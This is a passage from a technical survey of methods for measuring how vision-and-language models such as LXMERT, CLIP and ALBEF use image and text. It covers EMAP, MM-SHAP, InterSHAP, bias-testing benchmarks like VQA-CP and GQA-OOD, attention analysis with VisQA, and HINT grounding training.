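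The measures also respond to different changes. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises but accuracy stays the same, because that answer is still the most probable. The two studies also tested different versions of LXMERT. Gat and colleagues used the official version, which had been trained to answer questions, while Frank and colleagues used the retrained one, which had not.

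Parcalabescu and Frank blame the disagreement on the use of accuracy, although Frank and colleagues had measured loss. They propose MM-SHAP, discussed in the next section, as an alternative. Their criticism does apply to the Perceptual Score, which misses the image's influence on wrong answers for the same reason the deletion test does.

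## Separating image, text and interaction in a prediction: EMAP and MM-SHAP

A model can use both the question and the image without combining them. It might raise the score of "black" by 2 whenever the question asks about a cat's colour, and by 1 whenever the photograph is dark. Removing either input would lower the score, but the score wouldn't depend on the cat's own colour. Input ablation can't distinguish this model from one whose response to the photograph depends on the question. Only the second model's score contains a cross-modal interaction, a part that no sum of a text score and an image score can reproduce.

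*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) introduced EMAP, which removes the interaction between image and text from a model's predictions and measures how much accuracy falls. Parcalabescu and Frank's MM-SHAP divides the influence on a prediction between text and image. The two methods measure different things, since a model can depend equally on text and image without any interaction between them.

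### Running the model on every pairing

Hessel and Lee call a model additive if its score is a text score plus an image score, $f(t,v)=f_T(t)+f_V(v)$. EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive function projection, replaces a trained model's scores with the closest additive ones. It takes a dataset of $N$ texts with their $N$ images and runs the model on all $N^2$ pairings, including those that don't belong together. The new score for text $i$ and image $j$ is

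$$\hat f(t_i,v_j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k f(t_i,v_k)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_k f(t_k,v_j)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k,l}f(t_k,v_l)$$

The first term is the text's average score over all images, and the second is the image's average score over all texts. Both include the overall mean, so the third term subtracts it once. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign there, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the mean.)

Take two questions and two images, with a model whose score is positive for "yes" and negative for "no":

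| Question | Cat image | Dog image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it a cat?" | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| "Is it a dog?" | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model answers correctly all four times. For "Is it a cat?" with the cat image, EMAP gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and it gives the same score with the dog image. "Is it a dog?" gets 0 with both images. EMAP keeps the model's bias towards answering "yes" to the first question but removes its ability to check the question against the picture. The original scores minus the EMAP scores are 2, −2, −2 and 2. These differences are the interaction, which is positive when the animal in the picture matches the question and negative when it doesn't.

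Hessel and Lee prove that EMAP's scores are the closest additive approximation to the model's own, measured by the squared error over all $N^2$ pairings. The summed scores are unique, although one can move a constant from the text score to the image score without changing the sum. For a model with thousands of possible answers, EMAP treats each answer's score separately and then picks the answer with the highest new score.

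### What an additive score can do

An additive score ranks the photographs in the same order for every caption, so it is useless for retrieval. With 1,000 photographs and five captions for each, the same photograph would always come first and would be right for only 0.1 per cent of the captions. Any model that retrieves well must therefore use interactions. CLIP's encoders never exchange information, but its score still includes interactions because the cosine multiplies the entries of the image vector by those of the text vector.

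For other tasks, an additive score, which contains no interaction between text and image, can still give the right answer when that answer depends on both. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only if the text mentions a cat and the image shows one. A model can add 1 for the word, add 1 for the animal and subtract 1.5, so that the total is positive only when both are present.

Hessel and Lee examined this more generally with yes-or-no features. With one feature in the text and one in the image, there are 16 possible rules for the answer, and an additive score can reproduce 14 of them. In the other two, the answer is yes only when the features match, or only when they differ, as in the example with the cat and dog questions. With three features in each, Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random rules and found none that an additive score could reproduce perfectly.

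They also tested EMAP on artificial data, where the label depended on whether the product of a "text" vector and an "image" vector was positive or negative. A small neural network classified 99.0 per cent of the test examples correctly. After EMAP, it scored 53.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### LXMERT without interactions

Hessel and Lee then applied EMAP to LXMERT after training it on VQA v2 and GQA, the two datasets whose makers had tried to weaken language priors. They drew 15 random samples of 500 questions from each dataset and averaged the results. The last column gives the accuracy of older text-only LSTM models on the full test sets.

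| Dataset | LXMERT (%) | LXMERT after EMAP (%) | Always the most common answer (%) | Text-only LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 44.3 |
| GQA | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 | 41.1 |

Removing the interactions lowered LXMERT's accuracy by about 30 points on VQA v2 and 19 on GQA, so the model used them to answer questions. Without them, it still kept more than half of its accuracy on both datasets and did much better than always giving the most common answer would. Many questions could therefore be answered correctly without relating the picture to the question.

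The text-only LSTMs did slightly better than LXMERT after EMAP, even though EMAP keeps whatever the image contributes by itself. The test sets differ, but the result is also to be expected because the LSTMs were trained to answer from the question alone, whereas EMAP keeps only the additive part of a model trained to use both inputs together. The fall in accuracy therefore measures how much LXMERT relied on interactions, and probably overstates how much the questions required them.

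### Seven tasks from social media

Hessel and Lee also studied seven tasks that use posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. The data for these tasks had not been balanced the way it was in VQA v2 and GQA. Some of the researchers who introduced the tasks had stressed that a post's meaning depends on how its text and image work together.

For each task, Hessel and Lee trained an additive linear model and several models that can capture interactions between image and text, including LXMERT. They then applied EMAP to the best of these interactive models. AUC measures how well a model ranks examples, and a score of 50 is chance level.

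| Task | Measure | Linear model | Best interactive model | Same model after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| purpose of an Instagram post | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| semiotic relation of text and image, Instagram | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| contextual relation of text and image, Instagram | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| relation of text and image, Twitter | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| more popular of two Reddit posts | accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
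| sentiment, 603 tweets | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| sentiment, about 4,000 tweets | accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

The last row shows why comparing two models is not enough to establish that one gains from relating text to image. The interactive model beat the linear one by almost five points, but it kept nearly all of that lead after EMAP removed the interactions between text and image. It could also combine text features with one another and image features with one another, which the linear model could not do, and EMAP does not remove those combinations.

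EMAP hardly changed the individual predictions either. On six of the tasks, the model chose the same label before and after EMAP in more than 95 per cent of cases. Retraining the models with a different random seed changed about as many labels on average.

The exception was the Twitter task about how text and image relate, where F1 fell by 2.4 points. In one tweet, the text mentioned a dog's eyebrows, which are hard to spot in the photograph without reading the text first. LXMERT classified the tweet correctly, but applying EMAP made its answer wrong. Hessel and Lee warn against drawing conclusions from single cases like this.

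They offer three possible explanations for the small losses: the tasks may not require complex reasoning across text and image, the datasets may be too small for models to learn it, or the models may process the text and image too poorly to extract anything worth combining. EMAP can't show which explanation is correct, because it evaluates a particular trained model on a particular dataset, not the task.

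### The cost of EMAP and its dependence on the dataset

A sample of 500 questions requires 250,000 runs of LXMERT, and the 15 samples for each dataset required 3.75 million. A sample of 10,000 would require 100 million, so Hessel and Lee recommend repeated small samples when a test set is large. This is hardly a problem for CLIP, because it encodes texts and images separately.

The interaction that EMAP finds for one answer also depends on the other examples in the dataset. If we replace the dog image in the example above with a second cat image that gets the same scores, "Is it a cat?" gets 3 for both images and "Is it a dog?" gets −2 for both. These scores are already additive, so EMAP leaves them unchanged and finds no interaction, even though the model and its answer about the first cat image are the same as before. Hessel and Lee say that EMAP can help find individual examples worth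 inspecting, but it can't explain one answer independently of the dataset.

### Dividing a prediction among tokens

MM-SHAP starts from a single prediction. It uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players of a game. Here the players are the $n$ words and image patches, and the payoff $\mathrm{val}(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of token $j$ is

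$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[\mathrm{val}(S\cup\{j\})-\mathrm{val}(S)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the change in the output when token $j$ is added to the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $j$ in a random ordering of all the tokens. The Shapley value is therefore the token's average effect over all possible orderings.

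Suppose there are only two players, the whole question and the whole image. Let the probability of "black" be 0.1 with neither, 0.4 with the question alone, 0.2 with the image alone and 0.9 with both. The question adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The image adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

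An exact calculation for 40 tokens would need about a trillion combinations, so Parcalabescu and Frank draw $2n+1$ random combinations for $n$ tokens, or 81 in this case. They replace hidden words with mask tokens and turn hidden patches black. They also cut the image into more, smaller patches when the text is longer, to keep the numbers of words and patches similar. Most images end up with 16 patches.

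LXMERT takes 15 seconds per pair, compared with 3 for CLIP and 2 for ALBEF, because the object detector has to process every altered picture again. Rerunning the detector ensures that the remaining boxes can't contain traces of the hidden parts.

MM-SHAP then adds up the absolute Shapley values of the text tokens and of the image tokens, and calculates the text's share of the total:

$$\text{text share}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

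Because MM-SHAP uses absolute values, a word counts as influential whether it raises or lowers the output. The individual signed values still show the direction. In one test, Parcalabescu and Frank replaced a word in a caption with "keyboard", although the picture showed a phone. The new word lowered ALBEF's matching score, as it should, but raised those of CLIP and LXMERT. All three effects would count towards the text share in the same way.

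### LXMERT, CLIP and ALBEF compared

Parcalabescu and Frank tested LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF, each fine-tuned on a different task. They mostly had the models judge whether an image and a caption match. They used captions from COCO, random captions from other pictures, and VALSE, a benchmark that tests models with small changes to a caption, such as a wrong number or action. The table gives the average text shares in per cent. The VALSE column covers the unaltered captions.

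| Model | Matching COCO captions | Random captions | VALSE | Questions from VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 35.5 | 62.8 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| CLIP | 50.3 | 52.9 | 50.7 | |
| ALBEF, four versions | 56.6 to 64.1 | 54.3 to 62.8 | 56.0 to 62.4 | 66.7 (one version) |

On matching captions and on VALSE, LXMERT relied more on the image, CLIP relied on both inputs about equally, and ALBEF relied more on the text. Models of this type therefore don't all neglect the same input. Individual examples varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 12 points.

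LXMERT's preference for the image also depended on the input. With random captions, its text share rose from 35.5 to 62.8 per cent. In question answering, it was 51.5 per cent on VQA v2 and 57.8 per cent on GQA. Parcalabescu and Frank cite its 41.9 per cent text share on VALSE to support Frank and colleagues' finding that LXMERT prefers the image. They reject Gat and colleagues' finding that it relies more on text. But Gat and colleagues studied question answering, where MM-SHAP also gives the text a slightly larger share than the image.

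### The argument against measuring accuracy

Parcalabescu and Frank avoid accuracy mainly because it misses the image's influence on wrong answers, as in the deletion test. Accuracy also fails when the task is to detect mismatches. A model may correctly reject the caption "a cat" for a picture of a dog. If the picture is deleted, the model will probably still reject the caption, because nothing in the blank image shows a cat. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the image played no role, but the model may well have compared the caption with the original picture. Like the Perceptual Score, EMAP faces these objections when its effect is measured by the fall in accuracy.

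MM-SHAP avoids both problems because it measures changes in the output, whether or not the answer is right. But a share doesn't show how large those changes are. If every Shapley value shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the text share remains the same. The version of ALBEF trained on questions could no longer match captions to images and classified every VALSE pair the same way, yet MM-SHAP assigned it a text share of 62.4 per cent, the highest of all the models on that benchmark.

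A text share can also miss a bias that accuracy reveals. In one part of VALSE, which contains only small numbers, LXMERT preferred the correct caption 69.2 per cent of the time. In another part, the correct captions had larger numbers and the wrong ones had numbers from 0 to 3, which are more common in training data. LXMERT's accuracy fell to 42.6 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but its text share barely changed, from 47.3 to 46.4 per cent. Parcalabescu and Frank take this stability as evidence that MM-SHAP measures something other than performance. They are right, but it also means that an ordinary text share doesn't rule out a model's reliance on common numbers.

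### The same share with and without interaction

A modality share doesn't measure interaction. The table compares the model from the example above (A) with another model (B). The first four rows give the probability of "black".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| question only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| image only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| both inputs | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of the question | 0.5 | 0.5 |
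| Shapley value of the image | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| text share | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| interaction | 0.4 | 0 |

In model B, the question adds 0.5 and the image adds 0.3, whether or not the other is present. In model A, the two together add 0.4 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley values give half of this extra amount to each input, so we can't tell from them that it came from the combination.

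Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, keep the interaction separate. Their measure, InterSHAP, divides the interaction by the sum of the absolute values of the image effect, the text effect and the interaction. Model A gets 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4), or 50 per cent, and model B gets 0.

Wenderoth and colleagues also compared InterSHAP with EMAP on artificial data. When the labels were random, a small network scored 57.8 per cent on InterSHAP, but EMAP lowered its F1 by only 0.6 points. The network had learned to combine its inputs, but in a way that couldn't help it predict random labels. They therefore criticise EMAP for depending on performance and on labelled data. This criticism applies to measuring the fall in accuracy or F1, but not to counting how many predictions EMAP changes, which Hessel and Lee also did and which requires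 no labels. Wenderoth and colleagues also state that EMAP handles only two modalities, although Hessel and Lee note that it extends easily to more.

Interaction and contribution can also differ in practice. *Lluna*, a 2026 paper on models with missing inputs, reports Shapley values for a task with audio, video and subtitles. On average, the subtitles contributed almost nothing, at −0.007 nats (a unit of information), but their interactions with the audio and the video were both positive, at about 0.029 nats. The subtitles made the other two inputs more useful, which their contribution alone would not show.

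A model may also make little use of interaction even when its design allows it. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) compares four networks that predict how long patients with a brain tumour survive. The network with cross-attention had the lowest InterSHAP value, 3.03 per cent, but predicted survival much better than the simplest network, which had the highest, 4.82 per cent. Four networks are too few to establish a general pattern.

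*Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that InterSHAP's estimates varied too much to compare methods on test sets of 686 and 138 examples. InterSHAP also gives one number for the whole image and text, so it can't show which word interacted with which part of the image. That requires calculating interactions between individual tokens, as Baniecki and colleagues did for CLIP.

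### Masks and patch sizes

$\mathrm{val}(S)$ depends on how one hides the other tokens. LXMERT and ALBEF were pre-trained on text with mask tokens, but not on photographs with squares blacked out. If the black squares affect a model's output for reasons other than the missing content, the image's share will be too high. They may also change the boxes that LXMERT's detector draws.

The patch size matters because MM-SHAP takes absolute values before it adds them up. Suppose the words have a total of 0.3, one patch has a value of 0.2 and its neighbour has −0.1. The image's total is also 0.3, so the text share is 50 per cent. If we merge the two patches and their effects simply add up, the new patch has a value of 0.1 and the text share rises to 75 per cent, although the model and the picture are the same. Parcalabescu and Frank's rule of matching the number of patches to the number of words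 makes the comparison more even, but the same photograph then gets different patches when its caption is longer.

Random sampling has a similar effect. A token with no influence should have a Shapley value of zero, but an estimate from 81 combinations will usually be slightly above or below zero. Its absolute value is positive either way, so averaging over many examples doesn't cancel out these errors. With equal numbers of words and patches, they could push the shares towards 50 per cent. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the number of combinations had very little effect on averages over a whole dataset, so the distortion may be small.

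### Text shares in generative models

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended MM-SHAP to models that generate their answers. They computed Shapley values for every generated token, rescaled them so that each token counted equally, and averaged them. On 100 questions from VQA, the text shares of four models ranged from 85 to 97 per cent, far above LXMERT's 51.5 per cent. When the models explained their answers, the text shares were between 1 and 30 points lower.

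These models appear to depend much more on text than the older ones, but the two sets of results aren't fully comparable. The generative models receive longer prompts, so Parcalabescu and Frank used 36 patches for most images instead of 16. The prompts may also contain instructions about the form of the answer, and hiding those words could change the output considerably even if they are unrelated to the question's content.

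Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, criticise MM-SHAP for discarding the direction of effects and the interactions, and for its sensitivity to masking. Their alternative uses no masking. It groups a model's internal vectors into clusters and estimates how much information about the output comes only from the text, only from the image, from either one, or from the two together (synergy).

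However, Amit and colleagues' final score is again a share, and it uses only the information unique to the text or the image. In a test with two random inputs, each input's share was about 50 per cent whether the output was their sum or their product. Like MM-SHAP, the score therefore can't distinguish an output with no interaction (the sum) from one that consists entirely of interaction (the product). When they replaced the text with meaningless filler, the text share fell only from 57.4 to 52.3 per cent.

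The two methods give very different results for similar models. Amit and colleagues found a text share of 59 per cent on VQA for LLaVA-1.5. Parcalabescu and Frank found 87 per cent for BakLLaVA, which has the same architecture but a different language model. Neither percentage measures how many answers the models could have guessed from the question alone.

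## When models answer from the question instead of the image

A model may have a high text share because it depends on every word of the question, or because it gives the usual answer to that kind of question. One can distinguish these cases by asking questions whose usual answer is wrong. Researchers built several test sets around such questions, and LXMERT and similar models did worse on them than on ordinary test sets. Researchers also looked for the cause in the attention heads of a small LXMERT, and tried to correct the problem in an older model by training it to rely on image regions that people had marked.

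### Changing the usual answer after training

The creators of VQA-CP (the "CP" stands for "changing priors") built it in 2018 from the training and validation questions of VQA. They pooled the questions, grouped them by their first words and correct answer, and split them again so that the usual answers differ between training and test. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues give the example of questions that begin "What sport", for which the most common answer might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

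In one set of experiments, UpDn, an attention-based model that predates these transformers, answered 62.85 per cent of the questions correctly on VQA v2 and 39.49 per cent on VQA-CP. Its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 80.89 to 45.21 per cent, which is worse than random guessing, as one would expect from a model that repeats the answers that were common in training.

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) compares scores for more models, including two transformers, MCAN and LXMERT. MCAN resembles LXMERT but lacks its pre-training. The paper gives no VQA-CP score for LXMERT. The last two columns show scores on the paper's own test, GQA-OOD. All figures are percentages.

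| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP | GQA-OOD, frequent answers | GQA-OOD, rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the most common answer | 32.1 | 8.8 | 24.1 | 17.8 |
| text-only LSTM | 43.0 | 22.1 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| UpDn | 63.5 | 40.1 | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| MCAN | 66.1 | 42.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| LXMERT | 69.9 | | 57.7 | 49.8 |

MCAN lost about 24 points on VQA-CP, as much as UpDn, so a transformer design alone did not prevent the drop. But a model can lose that much without ignoring the picture. When a picture is unclear, it is sensible to favour the most common answer, and VQA-CP penalises this by changing which answers are common. Kervadec and colleagues object that such artificial changes don't reflect the real world. They also point out, as earlier critics had, that VQA-CP has no validation set, so researchers often tuned their methods on the test questions, and that some methods exploited the knowledge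 that the test reverses the training frequencies.

### Rare and frequent answers

GQA-OOD, for "out of distribution", leaves the training data alone and reports accuracy separately for frequent and rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues used GQA's annotations to group questions by type and subject, such as the colour of roses or the objects on a wall. They kept the groups with uneven answers, which they identified by the normalised entropy

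$$\bar e=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$ and $d$ is the number of different answers. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common, and they kept groups below 0.9. Within a group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer.

Suppose a group has 100 questions about the colour of cats, and the answer is "black" 60 times, "white" 25 times, "grey" 10 times and "ginger" 5 times. The normalised entropy is about 0.75, so the group stays. Each answer occurs 25 times on average, which puts the limit at 30, so every answer except "black" counts as rare. This definition is generous, since "white" is right for a quarter of the questions.

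LXMERT scored 57.7 per cent on frequent answers and 49.8 per cent on rare ones, the best of all the models on both. Its relative drop was much smaller than that of the LSTM given only the question. LXMERT did worse under stricter definitions of "rare". Among questions with rare answers, it gave a frequent answer 25 per cent of the time when the limit for "rare" was 1.2 times the average, and 42 per cent when the limit was 0.3 times the average.

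Kervadec and colleagues checked whether the test responds to language priors by training UpDn once on GQA's balanced training set and once on the raw, unbalanced one. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, barely differed, at 60.7 per cent with the balanced set and 59.8 per cent with the unbalanced one. On the rarest answers, accuracy was 24.6 and 18.3 per cent.

Results on GQA-OOD also cast doubt on progress measured with VQA-CP. One method, LM, adds a guess based on the type of question to the model's prediction during training and removes it for the test, so that the model is less likely to learn the guess itself. LM raised UpDn's score on VQA-CP from 40.1 to 52.0 per cent but lowered its accuracy on GQA-OOD's rare answers from 42.1 to 32.2 per cent. Kervadec and colleagues tested two other variants without such a guess at test time, and both also did worse on rare answers than plain UpDn.

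### Shortcuts that need the image

A model can take a shortcut and still use the image. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for such shortcuts in the training set of VQA v2. For each example, they recorded the words in the question, the objects a detector had found in the image and the answer. They searched for combinations of words and objects that predicted an answer, and kept those that matched about eight or more training examples and were right for at least 30 per cent of them.

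The search produced about 1.12 million rules, about 90 per cent of which combined words with objects. One rule gives the answer "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It was right for 98.05 per cent of the 667 matching training examples and 98.97 per cent of the 291 matching validation examples. One exception was the question "What sport field is in the background?", where the picture contained a racket but the right answer was "soccer". UpDn and ViLBERT both answered "tennis", and a model that received only the question answered "baseball".

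The picture therefore probably did affect ViLBERT's answer. If so, input ablation would show that the image mattered, and a faithful relevance map would highlight the racket, which most people would accept as good evidence for tennis. Such a rule doesn't require an interaction between question and image. The words can raise the scores for all sports while the racket raises the score for "tennis". This may partly explain why LXMERT kept more than half its accuracy on VQA v2 after EMAP.

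Dancette and colleagues collected the validation questions on which their rules fail into a test called VQA-CE, for "counterexamples". Any model trained on VQA v2 can be tested on it without retraining. Accuracy dropped considerably on these questions, and most methods for reducing bias did not improve it significantly. Some of the drop may be due to the questions being unusual. For example, one asks for the colour of a pink snow suit, but the rule for "what", "color", "is" and "snow" predicts white. But the models' predictions also correlated strongly with those of several rules, including on questions where the rules were wrong.

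Models can also easily guess the answers to counting questions, because small numbers are common. *Seeing past words* (2020) tested ViLBERT and LXMERT on counting and found that they fell back on frequent numbers. LXMERT's low accuracy on larger numbers in VALSE is consistent with this finding.

### A model with exact object labels

None of these tests shows why a model guesses. It may never have learned to do anything else, or it may guess because the detector missed the object the question is about. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) argue that poor visual input is the main cause. They trained a small LXMERT, with four heads per layer instead of twelve, on the objects GQA's annotators had listed for each picture. They compared this model, which they called an oracle, with the same network trained on the detector's boxes.

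The oracle answered 91.5 per cent of GQA's validation questions correctly, compared with 61.7 per cent for the ordinary model. The gap was even larger for rare answers, where the oracle scored about 80 per cent and the ordinary model about 20. The oracle's accuracy hardly depended on how rare an answer was, so rare answers were not inherently hard.

However, the oracle had an unusual advantage because Hudson and Manning generated GQA's questions from the same annotations it receives as input. Every object in a question is therefore in the oracle's input list, often under the same name. The comparison shows how much detector errors reduce performance, but answering from such a list is also simpler than answering from a photograph.

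### How focused each head is

Kervadec and colleagues then compared the attention heads of the two models. They describe reasoning as manipulating words and objects to answer a new question, the opposite of exploiting biases. They measured a head's focus with the k-number, the smallest number of tokens that together receive 90 per cent of a token's attention. For example, $k$ is 1 if "cat" gives 0.95 of its attention to one of 36 boxes, and 33 if it spreads its attention evenly over them. They expressed $k$ as a share of all tokens and took the median over the tokens in each head.

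Many of the oracle's heads changed their attention with the question. In one co-attention layer, three of the four heads became focused when the question required choosing a colour, while the fourth spread its attention evenly. Attention tended to be even for questions about general properties of a scene, such as the weather. Kervadec and colleagues represented each question by the k-numbers of 80 heads and plotted the results in two dimensions. Questions that required similar operations formed clusters for the oracle but were much more mixed for the ordinary model.

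The k-number measures only how concentrated a head's attention is. As Kervadec and colleagues point out, a head can have the same low value for two questions while attending to quite different objects. A low value is also compatible with a shortcut, for example if the head always attends to the racket and a later layer then outputs "tennis".

They therefore also changed the attention weights, as the earlier studies of heads had not. They replaced the weights in all heads of one type with equal ones and measured the oracle's accuracy:

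| Heads with equal weights | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 91.5 |
| boxes drawing on boxes | 91.4 |
| boxes drawing on words | 68.1 |
| words drawing on boxes | 52.8 |
| words drawing on words | 37.9 |

The focus of attention clearly affected the answers, except in attention among the boxes. Kervadec and colleagues infer that most of the reasoning takes place in the word vectors, which take in information from the image. This is plausible, since LXMERT takes its answer from the text side. They also describe the oracle as resilient when the boxes' attention to words loses its focus, but a drop of 23 points is too large to call resilience. The network had no chance to adapt to equal weights, so part of each drop may come from disrupting the later layers.

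In another test, the researchers made attention uniform in randomly chosen co-attention heads. The oracle's accuracy fell early for questions that involved verifying something or the word "and", but for other operations it fell only after many heads had been changed. In the ordinary model, the drop in accuracy was unrelated to the operation.

### From the oracle to an ordinary model

An oracle is useless for new photographs, which come without annotations. Kervadec and colleagues therefore used its weights as the starting point for an ordinary model, replaced the first image layers with random ones, and continued training on the detector's boxes. They could also insert LXMERT's usual pre-training before the final training on questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

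| Small LXMERT | GQA | GQA-OOD, frequent answers | GQA-OOD, rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on questions only | 52.4 | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| started from the oracle | 56.8 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| usual pre-training | 56.8 | 54.7 | 47.5 |
| both | 57.8 | 55.2 | 48.3 |

The transfer worked, and it needed no annotations at test time. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on rare answers and 6.0 on frequent ones, so the gap between them did not close. Kervadec and colleagues nonetheless emphasise the gain on rare answers as evidence that the model relied less on biases. The usual pre-training brought nearly the same gain, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from a better starting point rather than from the oracle's particular reasoning patterns. On VQA v2, where people wrote the questions, adding the transfer to pre-training raised accuracy from 69.7 to 70.2 per cent.

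After the transfer, some heads still changed focus with the question type, though less than in the oracle. The experiment does not show that these heads caused the improvement.

### Looking for guesses with VisQA

Much of this work grew out of *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021), an interactive tool for inspecting the small LXMERT one question at a time. It displays all the heads, coloured by k-number, and lets users open any attention table, ask new questions or even out the weights of selected heads. Jaunet and colleagues' working hypothesis is that a transformer's attention maps show whether it is reasoning or exploiting biases.

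Their leading example is the question "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" The knife was at the bottom, but the ordinary model answered "yes" with more than 95 per cent confidence. A preference for the usual answer can't explain this mistake, because "no" was right for 67 per cent of such questions. VisQA showed that the detector had not found the knife and that no attention head linked the word "knife" to it. One head linked the word mostly to fruit. The oracle linked the word to the annotated knife. The model initialised from the oracle linked it to two boxes labelled as handles, and correctly answered "no".

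In this case, the attention maps led to the missing box, a cause that one could check independently. In other cases, the evidence came more from changing the input or the weights. When asked "Is this a mirror or a sofa", a model correctly answered "mirror", which is the right answer to that question 85 per cent of the time. When asked whether there was a mirror in the picture, it answered "no", which showed without any attention map that the first answer was a guess.

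The strongest case for looking inside the model comes from questions containing "and". When asked whether a picture contained both knives and pizzas, the model started from the oracle answered "yes", although there was no knife. It answered correctly when the nouns were swapped, apparently because it ignored the first one. VisQA showed little attention to "and" but focused attention to "both" in 19 heads. After the researchers evened out the attention in those heads, the model answered "no" in either order. The same change raised accuracy from 62 to 76 per cent on the 34 evaluation questions that contained "and". That is about five more correct answers, so the result is suggestive at best, but it links the attention patterns to the model's answers.

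Jaunet and colleagues also asked six experts in neural networks, none of whom had worked on the tool, to use VisQA on six questions with the model's answers hidden. The experts' predictions of whether the model would be right were correct about 75 per cent of the time, and their predictions of which answer it would give were correct 61 per cent of the time. Their precision in judging whether it exploited a bias was 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

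The last figure is weak support for the hypothesis. Six experts and six questions gave at most 36 judgements, and those about the same question were not independent. No comparison group worked without the attention maps, so the experts may have judged partly from the picture and the question. The correct verdict on bias came from a rule that counted a model as biased if it gave a wrong answer among the most frequent 20 per cent for that kind of question when the right answer was among the rarest 20 per cent. This rule never counts a correct guess as bias, but it does count mistaking a missing object for a more common one. The experts were therefore predicting a particular kind of mistake, which is useful but different from recognising reasoning.

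### Training a model to rely on the right regions

If explanations can reveal that a model neglects the image, correcting those explanations might also correct the model. Selvaraju and colleagues tried this on UpDn in 2019 with a method called HINT, which uses the human attention maps from VQA-HAT. These maps were available for about 6 per cent of the training data.

HINT ranks the image boxes in two ways. The first ranking depends on how much of the human map lies inside each box. For the second, it computes a gradient-based importance for each box $r$,

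$$\alpha_r=\sum_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ri}}$$

where $y$ is the score of the correct answer and $x_{ri}$ are the numbers that describe the box. Training then minimises

$$L=\sum_{(r,r')\in S}|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r|+\lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

Here $S$ contains the pairs of boxes that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers. If the human map ranks the cat above the lamp, but the gradients are 0.2 for the cat and 0.5 for the lamp, the pair adds 0.3 to the penalty, and training pushes the model to react more to the cat.

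HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.49 to 46.73 per cent on VQA-CP and slightly, from 62.85 to 63.38 per cent, on VQA v2. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the same ranking penalty to UpDn's attention weights instead of its gradients, but this did not improve accuracy on VQA-CP, which was 39.37 per cent. They attribute this to later layers being able to ignore what the attention selects, much as Jain and Wallace had argued for text. When they masked one box at a time, the drops in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

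Two of HINT's own results raise doubts about whether it made the model look at the right things. The correlation between the model's gradients and human maps rose only from 0.007 to 0.06. Most of the accuracy gain also came from yes/no questions, although better use of the image should have helped with other kinds of questions too. Accuracy rose by 22 points on yes/no questions and 3 points on "other" questions, and fell slightly on counting questions.

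### The same gain from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the human maps inverted, so that the model learned to rely on the regions people had left blurred. They also tried random regions. They did the same with SCR, a related method that takes its important regions from written explanations. These are the accuracies on the VQA-CP test, in per cent:

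| Regions the model learned to rely on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| none (plain UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
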